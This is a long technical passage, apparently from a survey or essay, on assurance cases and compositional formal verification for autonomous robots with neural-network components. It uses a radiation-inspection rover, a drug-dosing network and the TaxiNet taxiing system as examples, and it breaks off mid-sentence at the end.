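*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes maintaining the assurance case throughout a robot's life. The example is a wheeled robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store. A separate program, the safety wrapper, slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level.

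The team built a plug-in that runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves a file of properties. It then generates a GSN argument with a top goal, a strategy of arguing over the properties, and one goal per property. Each property's goal has the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. As described, only saving a property file triggers the plug-in, so if an engineer changes only the model, the old results stay in the case until someone saves the properties again.

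Engineers also add labels to goals by hand, for example to name the runtime monitor that checks an assumption or to estimate the cost of renewing the evidence. In the full design, a monitor that detects a violation would reopen the affected goal. After a software update, the labels would help engineers decide which checks to repeat first. The team has built only the design-time part so far.

The example contains another property that does not match its description. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower Caution mode. The formula is

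$$P_{\geq 1}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,(\textit{rad} = 1 \wedge \textit{sw} = 1)\,]$$

where **F** means "eventually", *rad* = 1 is a warning reading and *sw* = 1 is Caution mode. It requires every mission to include a moment with both. In the printed model a move has about an 8 percent chance of producing a warning, so over 70 percent of missions never have one, and the formula is false however well the wrapper works. The intended property is that *whenever* a warning occurs, Caution mode follows. This would fail too, for a more interesting reason: PRISM chooses at random which part of the model acts next, so the robot can drive on to a safe waypoint before the wrapper reacts. An engineer would then have to find out whether the real software can do the same.

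One of the team's FDR4 checks allows only a stop command after a critical reading but, like the York template, does not require the wrapper to issue it. Another tests whether the wrapper can deadlock. A wrapper that passes both cannot freeze after a critical reading, so it must issue the stop command.

Both approaches leave a good deal of work to people:

| Step | Yan and colleagues | Abeywickrama and colleagues |
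|---|---|---|
| Modelling the software | Mostly manual | Manual |
| Expressing requirements formally | Manual template, then automatic | Manual |
| Repeating checks after a change | Automatic once someone starts the workflow | Automatic for PRISM when someone saves a property file |
| Attaching results to the case | Automatic | Automatic for PRISM, manual for FDR4 |
| Finding the cause of a failed check | Manual, with the tools' diagnostics | Manual, with the tools' diagnostics |
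| Showing that the model matches the robot's code | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row is the side claim G5.2. In the York workflow, a claim may state that a requirement "is implemented", but its supporting evidence is about the RoboChart model, so the case also needs an argument about the code.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

The doubts about the Jackal's case belong in the case itself. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or why its support might be inadequate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and the Jackal provides an example of each:

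- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. The drive that ended 43 cm from its destination rebuts G3.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The simulated sensors have no noise, so the test drives may be unrepresentative.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. The rover that never moves undercuts the step from the contracts to G1.

According to Yu and colleagues, a GSN extension lets an author add a goal that challenges another part of the argument and mark a relationship as defeated.

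Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to the method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the steps of an argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. An author who follows this rule has to state and support G6 instead of going straight from four nodes to G1. The method also requires accepted claims to be indefeasible, which means that the author has dealt with every known defeater that could change the decision and has good reason to think that no new information would raise another.

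Some doubts remain in any real case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. When a defeater challenges the evidence, the developers can refute it, change the system or the case to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt that the people approving the system must accept. The example treats the doubt as minor because it assumes that monitoring might detect an attack late but would not miss it. Calling the doubt minor is reasonable only if an attacker can't do much damage before detection. Assurance 2.0 leaves its users to set the threshold for what counts as minor.

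In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a finished case by its logical soundness, its probabilities, how it has stood up to challenge, and its residual risks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026) gives a method for the probabilities.

This only helps if someone finds the defeaters. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, point out that the search has no standard structure, and they sort real examples into seven categories that could serve as a starting point. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. A reviewer can then check whether the developers had good grounds for dismissing a defeater.

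### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The format encourages this bias because the author starts with the desired conclusion and then collects support for it.

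The Jackal study contains a possible example. Luckcuck and colleagues judged Navigation by its mean error, although they reported a drive outside the tolerance. Someone asked to argue that Navigation did *not* meet its contract would probably have started with the worst drive.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, accept that the concern is valid but reply that the best defence is vigorous, sceptical debate, and that recorded defeaters give the participants specific doubts to examine. Assurance 2.0 also encourages developers to write counter-cases, which are full arguments that the top claim is false.

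This is a good reply if the critics are independent and know the system well. A team can also make its argument look stronger than it is by filling the case with weak objections and refuting them all, and *Defeater Cards* warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Yu and colleagues note that outside reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and that very long documents can lead them to check presentation more than content. Yu and colleagues also tried four language models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and gave advice too general to be useful, so people still had to check their reviews. Current models are much more capable and may do better.

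### A branch for a machine-learned component

Another way to limit bias is to have different people test a component, using data that its developers have never seen. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021, includes this in a method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. Suppose the Jackal had a camera and a neural network that detects people in its path. AMLAS would divide the work into six stages, each with a GSN pattern for the author to fill in:

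1. **Scoping.** Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and decide what the network has to contribute. If the rover must never hit anyone, its speed and braking distance determine how early the network has to detect a person.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as a minimum detection rate at five metres, in dim light as well as bright.
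3. **Data.** They specify and collect images, and argue that these are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. A collection without crouching people would be incomplete.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train and compare networks, and record why they chose the final design.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen network on the verification set. They may also use formal methods.
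6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the rover and test the two together. They also plan for wrong outputs and for conditions that differ from those in the data, such as a dirty lens.

The result would form a fifth branch under S1, with its own version of the side claims. Engineers address the claim "The property says what was meant" in the second stage, where they have to decide, for instance, whether someone half hidden behind a tank counts as a person the network must detect. The environment assumption becomes the claim that the verification images represent the deployment distribution. The first stage links this branch to the others, because a change in Navigation's top speed changes how early the network must detect someone, and engineers have to revisit the later stages.

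## Where the argument fails when a component is a neural network

A branch built with AMLAS ends in test results, but the composition rules of Luckcuck and colleagues need contracts that hold for every input. One change to the Jackal shows the conflict. Its Radiation Sensor runs a program that compares a number with two thresholds, and the hand proof shows that a model of this program grades every reading correctly. Suppose the store has a dial radiation meter on the wall at each waypoint, and the operator replaces the rover's detector and program with a camera and a neural network. The other three nodes stay the same. The network grades each image of the dial as green, orange or red, and in tests it graded 97 percent of images correctly.

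### A derivation that works for any network

The Agent's contract assumes only that the status it receives is red, orange or green. A network with three output classes cannot produce anything else, so an engineer can prove the following guarantee for the new Radiation Sensor without examining what the network has learned:

$$\textit{status} \in \{\textit{red}, \textit{orange}, \textit{green}\}$$

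Rule R3 requires that every node meet its contract (the node premise) and that the senders' guarantees together imply the receiver's assumption (the side condition). The side condition holds as easily as it did for the proved program, so the rule again implies that the Agent eventually meets its own guarantees.

Suppose the training went wrong and the network outputs green for every image. That output would have broken the old sensor's contract, but it satisfies the new guarantee. At a waypoint where the dial shows 400, well into the red range, the Agent receives "green", inspects the waypoint and drives on. The derived property holds, but the rover stays in a dangerous area, because none of the premises connects the word "green" to the radiation.

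Ordinary test scores can also hide the fault. If 97 percent of the test images show dials in the green range, a network that always outputs green scores 97 percent and misses every dangerous waypoint.

The operator needs a stronger conclusion. With *r* for the true radiation level at the rover's waypoint, it is

$$r \geq 120 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\,(\textit{command} = \textit{move}(\textit{exit}))$$

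To derive this, an engineer would have to repair the Agent's exit guarantee and strengthen its assumption to *status* = *grade*(*r*), where *grade* applies the contract's thresholds of 120 and 250. For the original sensor, the hand proof supports the matching guarantee, provided that the detector is accurate and the code matches the model. For the network, the node premise becomes

$$\forall x, r \cdot \textit{shows}(x, r) \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\,(\textit{status} = \textit{grade}(r))$$

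where *shows*(*x*, *r*) means that *x* is an image of a dial at level *r*. The stronger conclusion depends on this formula, and nobody knows how to prove it.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe the same gap for a car that has to stop at red lights. Their safety property is that whenever the light is red, the car's speed falls to zero within three seconds. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle starts from the class that the network outputs, so they also need a contract for the network to connect that class to the actual light. Graebener and colleagues also use separate variables for the true and perceived states, in an example based on Alice, Caltech's car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Their contract for the perception component says that if visibility is not poor, the component reports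 a car at the intersection exactly when there is one. Such a contract makes the missing premise explicit, but the premise still needs evidence.

### No specification for images

A proof needs a definition of *shows*(*x*, *r*) that specifies which arrays of pixels show which level, and nobody has one that covers glare, dirt, odd angles and cracked glass. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that safety analysis of such systems is hard because learned modules lack specifications. Checking every image is also infeasible. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, of which there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$, a number with more than four million digits. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network gives the same output for every image close to a labelled one, but the rover's images may not be close to any labelled image.

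Some images do not determine the level. If glare hides the needle, the same image could come from a dial at 100 or at 300, and no network can grade both cases correctly. The contract then needs either an assumption that excludes such images or a fourth output, "unknown". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that learned components report an unknown or degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful value without warning. On the Jackal, adding "unknown" would break the side condition, because the Agent's contract allows only three words. Someone would have to extend that contract, for example by requiring the rover to leave after "unknown" too.

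The change also makes the runtime monitors less useful. The original sensor's reading travels in a ROS message, so a monitor can compare it with the grade. After the change, the messages contain an image and the word "green", but not the true level. Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties depend on physical states that nobody can observe during operation. They also warn that an error can fit an interface's format and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. If a car's description of the scene omits a pedestrian, its planner can plan correctly from that description and the car can still hit the pedestrian.

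Published guarantees often leave this premise out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems. Only 8.5 percent of the labels given to these assumptions were for sensing and perception, and the papers rarely stated what they assumed about a neural network.

### A success rate in place of "for all"

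Without a proof, developers can test the network, as Luckcuck and colleagues expect for nodes of this kind. The result is a statistical claim that the network is right about 97 percent of the time on images like those in the test set. The node premise starts with "for all", so a single wrongly graded image makes it false, and a score of 97 percent is evidence against it. Păsăreanu and colleagues accept testing for some components because it lets their method scale to larger systems, but they note that it gives "only empirical guarantees". An engineer who files the test report under "contract met" and then applies R3 is treating a statistical claim as a universal one.

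The errors also accumulate over a mission. If they are independent, the chance that the network grades all 12 waypoints correctly is $0.97^{12} \approx 0.69$. Without independence, the success rate at each waypoint gives only a range. The chance of at least one error cannot be more than the sum of the 12 error rates, 0.36, or less than the error rate at any one waypoint, 0.03. Therefore

$$1 - 12 \times 0.03 = 0.64 \;\leq\; P(\text{all 12 correct}) \;\leq\; 0.97$$

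The lower limit is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, uses it to combine the success rates of three layers of contracts and notes that no tighter bound follows from the separate rates alone.

| Pattern of errors | Chance that all 12 grades are correct | In 100 missions |
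|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per mission | 64% | 36 missions with one error each |
| Independent | 69% | About 31 missions with at least one error |
| At all 12 waypoints or at none | 97% | 3 missions with 12 errors each |

Each pattern averages 36 wrong grades per 100 missions. The last pattern, which a smeared lens could cause, has the best figure in the table but may be the most dangerous, because the rover would have no working radiation check on those three missions.

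The pattern of errors matters less when the network is more accurate. To get all 12 grades right on 95 percent of missions, the network must grade 99.57 percent of images correctly if errors are independent, and 99.58 percent without that assumption.

The 97 percent is also an estimate. If it comes from 97 correct grades in 100 tests, the true rate could be as low as 92.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of 12 correct grades would be 39 percent if errors are independent, and could be as low as 9 percent if they are not. The developers should also measure the success rate on dangerous dials separately, for example with a confusion matrix, which counts the reported grades for each true grade.

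### An assumption about many images at once

Each of these rates applies only to a particular distribution of images. The original sensor's contract assumed a reading of at least 0, which a monitor could check for every message. The network's contract has to assume that the rover's images come from the same distribution as the test images, which a monitor cannot check from a single image. A dim image may be a rare case from the expected distribution or the first of many from a different one.

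If another node supplied the images, the side condition would fail, because that node would have to guarantee a distribution and the contracts of Luckcuck and colleagues describe only one message at a time. The Jackal's images come from the physical world, so the assumption that they follow the test distribution becomes part of the derived property instead. The stronger conclusion then holds only if the mission's images follow that distribution, which someone has to show for this store.

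Li and colleagues express this dependence in a formula. Let $\hat{G}$ be a guarantee about a model *m* and its data *d*, and let *G* be the corresponding guarantee about the real system *w* in its environment *e*. An assumption *A* connects the two:

$$(m, d \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (w, e, m, d \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". One of their examples of *A* is "no distribution shift", meaning that the system's observations in use follow the same distribution as the data. If this assumption is false, the guarantee may still hold for the model but no longer supports a claim about the real system. They regard the assumption as testable because statistical tests can compare a collection of new observations with the old data. However, the Jackal sees only 12 dials per mission, and extra pictures of the same dial add little because they are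 nearly identical.

A different mix of images can change a network's success rate a great deal. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network for guiding aircraft on taxiways estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images and 53.87 percent of dark ones. Suppose the dial network grades 99 percent of well-lit images correctly but only 79 percent of dim ones, and a tenth of the test images were dim. Its overall score would be 97 percent. If the lights in the store fail, every image is dim, and the chance of 12 correct grades falls from 69 percent to about 6 percent, assuming independent errors. A brightness check on each image would catch this problem, but the engineers would need a separate check for every other condition that matters.

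### Errors that change the next image

The rover's next image depends on what the rover did after the previous one. Suppose the network grades an orange dial as green. The Agent drives on instead of leaving, and the rover may reach a place with more radiation. Radiation can produce bright specks in camera images, so the next image may be harder to grade than any in the test set, making a second error more likely.

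The network's contract and the Agent's contract depend on each other. The network's contract assumes that the images resemble the test images, which depends on where the Agent sends the rover. The Agent's guarantee that the rover leaves dangerous places depends on correct grades from the network. Luckcuck and colleagues exclude such circular contracts, so R3 would not apply even if someone could prove each contract separately.

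Sound rules for circular contracts exist. As Păsăreanu and colleagues explain, they rely on induction, for example over time. If the network and the Agent have met their contracts so far, the next image is suitable, so the next grade is correct, the next command is safe, and so on. This argument requires the network to be right at every step. With a 3 percent error rate, the network can be wrong at any waypoint, and the argument doesn't cover what happens after an error.

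*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) addresses a similar problem in automated aircraft landing. Its method requires knowing which states the aircraft can reach before anyone has proved where it will go, which the paper acknowledges "may seem circular". The solution is to start with a crude set certain to include every reachable state, establish a contract for the network over that whole set, and use the contract to prove something stronger. For the Jackal, this would mean testing the network in conditions from anywhere in the store, including places the rover should never enter.

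There is evidence that a language-model agent's errors can depend on its earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in roughly 20 percent of the annotated failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and 33 percent on WebShop (simulated online shopping). These figures come from reading the failures by hand, and the paper cautions that judging whether a step was correct is subjective. They are still a good reason not to multiply the success rates of an agent's steps as if the steps were independent.

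### Retraining

If developers find mistakes, they will probably retrain the network. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the node premise now concerns a different function, and the old test results no longer support it. The retrained network may do better on dim images but worse on dials it used to grade correctly, and nobody has a list of the inputs it now grades differently. By contrast, changing a threshold in the original program from 120 to 110 affects only readings between the two, and an engineer can quickly redo the proof.

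Contracts can limit how much evidence the team must replace. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers need not verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component satisfies the same contracts and interface requirements. For the dial network, showing this takes another round of tests. To claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 3 percent of grades are wrong, the team needs 99 images graded without an error, or more images if any grades are wrong. Developers who reuse the same images after every retraining may gradually fit the network to them, so each round needs new images. With weekly retraining, the team needs more than 5,000 images a year.

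A network that keeps learning during missions has no fixed version to test. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest verifying such components at runtime, but on this rover a monitor could not check the grades because no message contains the true level. Evidence can also become outdated while the network stays the same. For example, Zheng and colleagues describe how a change in the data can invalidate the tests that support a monitor's alarm threshold.

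### When the network makes the decisions

If a network replaces the Agent, which has so far been a Gwendolen program, the operator loses a different kind of evidence. Luckcuck and colleagues used AJPF to verify that if the Agent believes the radiation is red, it eventually believes it is going to the exit. A network contains only numbers, with no named beliefs or plans for the model checker to examine, so the formula does not refer to anything in it. The Agent's runtime monitor has the same problem because it relies on the beliefs the Agent publishes.

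*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) describes a similar limit in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo represents the board and the rules explicitly, which prevents illegal moves. But it uses a network to choose among the legal moves, and it cannot explain why a move is promising. Engineers could likewise add a filter that restricts a learned Agent to valid commands, but the filter would not block "move to waypoint 5" when the rover should be leaving, because that command is still valid.

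The loss is smaller if the network has few possible inputs. The Agent's decision depends on the rover's location (one of 13, including the exit), the radiation grade and which of the 12 waypoints it has inspected. There are $13 \times 3 \times 2^{12} = 159{,}744$ combinations. If a network takes only these inputs and has no memory or randomness, an engineer can run it on every combination and establish a claim about all its commands. This is not feasible for a network that takes images or free text.

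Explicit beliefs also help engineers distinguish a bad decision from bad information. Suppose a single network takes the camera image and outputs the command, and the rover drives past a red dial. The fault may lie in how the network processed the dial or in how it chose the command, and these need different repairs. Because no message passes between perception and decision, engineers also have no interface where they could place a contract, so they cannot use a composition rule to separate perception from decision.

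A language model can generate text stating its beliefs and plans before it issues commands. This text is another output of the network, so an engineer would need evidence that the commands follow from it. Chiatti and colleagues add that when a language model uses software tools over many steps, choosing the wrong tool or misinterpreting a result early can cause more errors later.

### Weaker contracts and claims about probability

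Many researchers would reply that composition does not fail here. They think it is a mistake to demand a perfect network, and would instead use weaker contracts and state the system's safety as a probability.

The dial network does not need to grade every dial correctly. The Agent treats orange and red alike, so a contract could allow either grade whenever the level is 120 or more. Grading a green dial as orange ends the mission early but does not endanger the rover. Păsăreanu and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic lights, where confusing green with red is unacceptable but classifying green as yellow may be tolerable.

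Perception contracts develop this idea further by specifying, for each state of the world, a set of outputs that the network is allowed to produce. Engineers have to show that the network stays within these sets and that the system is safe for every output they contain. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports that researchers have built perception contracts for lane keeping and automated landing from data, and that engineers can use them to prove system-level safety.

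The proof covers the second part, but evidence that the network stays within the sets must still come from data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that perception contracts assume a bound on the network's error, so it adds a step that validates the system in its deployment environment and gives probabilistic guarantees for both verification and validation. Watson and colleagues object that contracts cannot measure how safe a system is when the network fails to meet them, so they bound the probability of a system error instead.

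On the Jackal, the probabilities are easy to combine for a single waypoint. If the Agent always orders the rover out after an orange or red status, then

$$P(\text{exit command} \mid r \geq 120) \;\geq\; P(\textit{status} \in \{\textit{orange}, \textit{red}\} \mid r \geq 120)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the network reports orange or red for at least 99 percent of dangerous dials, the Agent orders the rover out with at least that probability. This is a useful safety claim, and a network that always outputs green would score 0 on it. *ScenicProver* (2025) gives proofs for combining contracts that each hold with a stated probability and confidence.

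The reply is right that a system argument doesn't need a perfect network. But its probabilities depend on the distribution of images, so they need new evidence after the network is retrained or the store changes. *CUBICS* (2026) makes the conditions more explicit by giving a component a separate contract for each situation, such as good or dim light, with a degree of belief in each guarantee. Engineers could use one component's guarantees to support the next component's assumptions, but the study evaluated components only individually and left combining them to future work.

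Zheng and colleagues also support probabilistic contracts, but warn against reducing proofs, test results and field observations to a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ in strength and depend on different assumptions. For language-model agents, even the separate probabilities are hard to estimate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues for probabilistic contracts but acknowledges that standard learning theory cannot provide these probabilities, because the steps in an agent's run are not independent samples from one distribution. None of the alternatives it reviews can handle changing conditions, different kinds of layers and correlated failures at once.

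## Bringing a neural network into the system proof

A test score cannot substitute for a proof that covers every input, but engineers can still include a learned component in the argument about the whole system. They can prove a weaker property of the network than full correctness, replace the network with a table of its measured errors, or work out which of its errors the system can tolerate.

### A lemma about the network

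Vehicle is a language for specifying what a neural network must do. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use it to divide a system proof in two. They write the system as $W(S(N))$, where $N$ is the network, $S$ is the conventional software that calls it and $W$ is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property $\Phi$, they look for a property $\psi$ of the network that makes both parts of this formula true:

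$$\psi(N) \;\wedge\; \forall f \cdot \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

An automatic solver checks the left part, which is about one trained network. The right part is about every function with the property $\psi$, so a person can prove it in a theorem prover without looking at the network's weights.

Their introductory example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step the network receives the current and previous sensor readings, $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Its specification is

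$$|s_t| \leq 3.25 \,\wedge\, |s_{t-1}| \leq 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |N(s_t, s_{t-1}) + 2s_t - s_{t-1}| < 1.25$$

The network must therefore stay within 1.25 of the simple controller $-2s_t + s_{t-1}$. Putting this into the equations of motion cancels most of the terms, and the car's next position is

$$p_{t+1} = \Delta w + d - 2\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in wind speed, $d$ is the network's deviation from the simple controller, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ are the sensor errors. The car is therefore less than $1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3$ units from the centre line. Its next sensor reading is below 3.25, so the specification applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, it follows by induction that the car stays within 3 units at every step. The induction works because the specification covers every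 reading in the range, whereas the dial network's 3 percent error rate rules out this kind of argument.

Other tools analyse a network and its surroundings together, but Daggitt and colleagues say their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps.

Vehicle translates one specification into a training objective for the network, a query for a solver, and a file for one of four theorem provers. In earlier work, Teuber and colleagues joined the solver's result to the system proof by hand. Generating the query and the prover file from the same specification reduces the risk of mismatches such as the slightly different thresholds in Curiosity's Dafny model and its monitor.

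### A drug-dosing device

The main case study is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A neural network sets the next dose based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit $C_{\textit{safe}}$, however many doses the patient receives.

After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Daggitt and colleagues require the device to wait at least until the last dose has peaked before giving another. The contribution of earlier doses can then only fall, so the total can never exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose. This gives the property that the network needs, for every input $x$ in the permitted ranges:

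$$C + \textit{peak}(N(x)) \leq C_{\textit{safe}}$$

They proved in the theorem prover Rocq that this property keeps the patient below the limit forever. The proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses induction on the number of doses.

The solver Marabou checked the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. Each hidden node outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its behaviour has two linear cases. Marabou searches for an input that violates the property, and splits the problem into these cases when necessary. With 192 nodes there are up to $2^{192}$ combinations, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups. Marabou found no violating input, so the property holds for every input in the ranges.

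The specification limits only overdoses. A network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it, so evidence that the treatment works has to come from elsewhere.

The generated Rocq file in the paper's appendix also doesn't quite fit the theorem. Daggitt and colleagues correctly say that the original specification is sufficient for the proof, but they adapted it because Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities. In the generated file, the dose is always greater than 0, and it is below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1 percent of the limit. When the concentration is exactly at the limit, any positive dose pushes it over, so these properties contradict what the theorem assumes about the network. With a limit of 30, the excess would be less than 0.0001, which is medically irrelevant, and proving the theorem for a slightly higher limit should fix the mismatch.

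The Rocq proof covers any patient whose absorption and elimination coefficients are positive and unequal, while Marabou checks the network for particular values. The command printed in the paper sets absorption to 3.5 and elimination to 4.5, but the generated file swaps them. With the values in the file, the same dose produces a peak 29 percent higher, so a result for one pair does not carry over to the other. An assurance case would need a record of the values Marabou used and a new check for each patient with different values.

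Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could invalidate the theorem without Rocq detecting it. Daggitt and colleagues expect future solvers to produce proofs that a theorem prover can check. For now, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the result. In Rocq and Agda, Vehicle uses the hash to detect whether someone has retrained the network since the check. The connections to the other two provers, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, do not have this safeguard yet.

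### How large a network solvers can handle

The dosing network is tiny, with about 9,100 weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 tools, which α,β-CROWN won. Marabou did not take part. The benchmarks range from small aircraft controllers to the image classifier VGGNet-16, which has about 138 million weights.

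These sizes are a poor guide to how hard it is to prove the lemmas a system proof needs, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs the property covers. The dosing property covers every permitted patient, whereas a proof about a large image classifier usually covers only slight variations of one picture.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried an intermediate approach in 2018 with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden nodes. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known answers into clusters, and used a solver to check whether the network gives the right answer throughout the region around each cluster. The solver proved 125 regions completely safe, and 52 more safe from particular wrong answers. Each region can become a contract, which assumes that the input lies in that region. Outside the proved regions,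 the aircraft needs a runtime guard that switches to a safe action.

Rounding is a further complication because many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues describe how this difference can make a counterexample near the boundary of a property appear or disappear. Their 2026 rules gave a separate label to counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A developer can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs.

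Nobody can write the property $\psi$ for the Jackal's dial network, so faster solvers will not provide a lemma for it. The method suits networks whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as a learned replacement for the Jackal's Agent.

### A table of errors in place of the network

For networks that take images, engineers can replace the camera and the network with a description of how often they are wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aeroplanes along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the line. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

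The team sorted distances into five classes and headings into three, and compared TaxiNet's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. For the heading, the confusion matrix is:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

To turn counts into probabilities, they divide each entry by the total of its row. With $C[s,y]$ for the number of images with true state $s$ and estimate $y$, the probability of estimating $y$ in state $s$ is

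$$\alpha(s,y) = \frac{C[s,y]}{\sum_{y'} C[s,y']}$$

A plane that is heading straight therefore gets the right estimate with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5 percent.

The next step is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Let $g$ be the controller, which turns an estimate into a command, and $f$ the dynamics, which turn a state and a command into the next state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

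$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(s,y)\,[f(s, g(y)) = s']$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the equation inside them is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the estimates that would take the plane to $s'$.

With the printed probabilities, when a plane is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller steers straight ahead 61 percent of the time, right 27 percent and left 12 percent. The plane therefore has a 39 percent chance of turning away from the line. A single wrong turn is not yet an error, because the controller can correct it at the next step. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability that wrong turns add up until the plane is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because the chain contains only the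 network's errors.

These probabilities are estimates, but the chain does not include their uncertainty. The network never estimated "right" for any of the 2,101 images of a plane heading left, so this mistake has a probability of zero in the chain. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent. The team also calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but could not go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. They left out transitions that never occurred in the data.

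They then added a guard that looks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. When an image fails this check, the system takes another picture, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82 percent of the images passed, and heading accuracy was 76 percent on those images, compared with 70 percent on all images. The model treats each new picture as independent, which puts the probability of three failures in a row at about 0.6 percent. But pictures taken moments apart in the same light will often fail together, so the plane would probably stop more often than the model predicts.

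### Multiplying scenarios together

A single confusion matrix also mixes good conditions with bad ones. TaxiNet is far less accurate in dark images than in bright ones, so Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting. They call a condition with a fixed number of steps a scenario, for example 20 steps in the dark. With $P_e$ for the matrix of transition probabilities in condition $e$, they summarise a scenario of $H$ steps as

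$$P_e^{H} = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The vector $b$ contains the probability of an error from each starting state. The matrix $A$ contains the probabilities of finishing without an error in each possible state. The bottom row means that an error is permanent. Running one scenario after another gives the summary

$$(A_1, b_1)(A_2, b_2) = (A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2)$$

The system fails either in the first scenario, or by surviving it and failing in the second. In a small example that Watson and colleagues use, there are two starting states with

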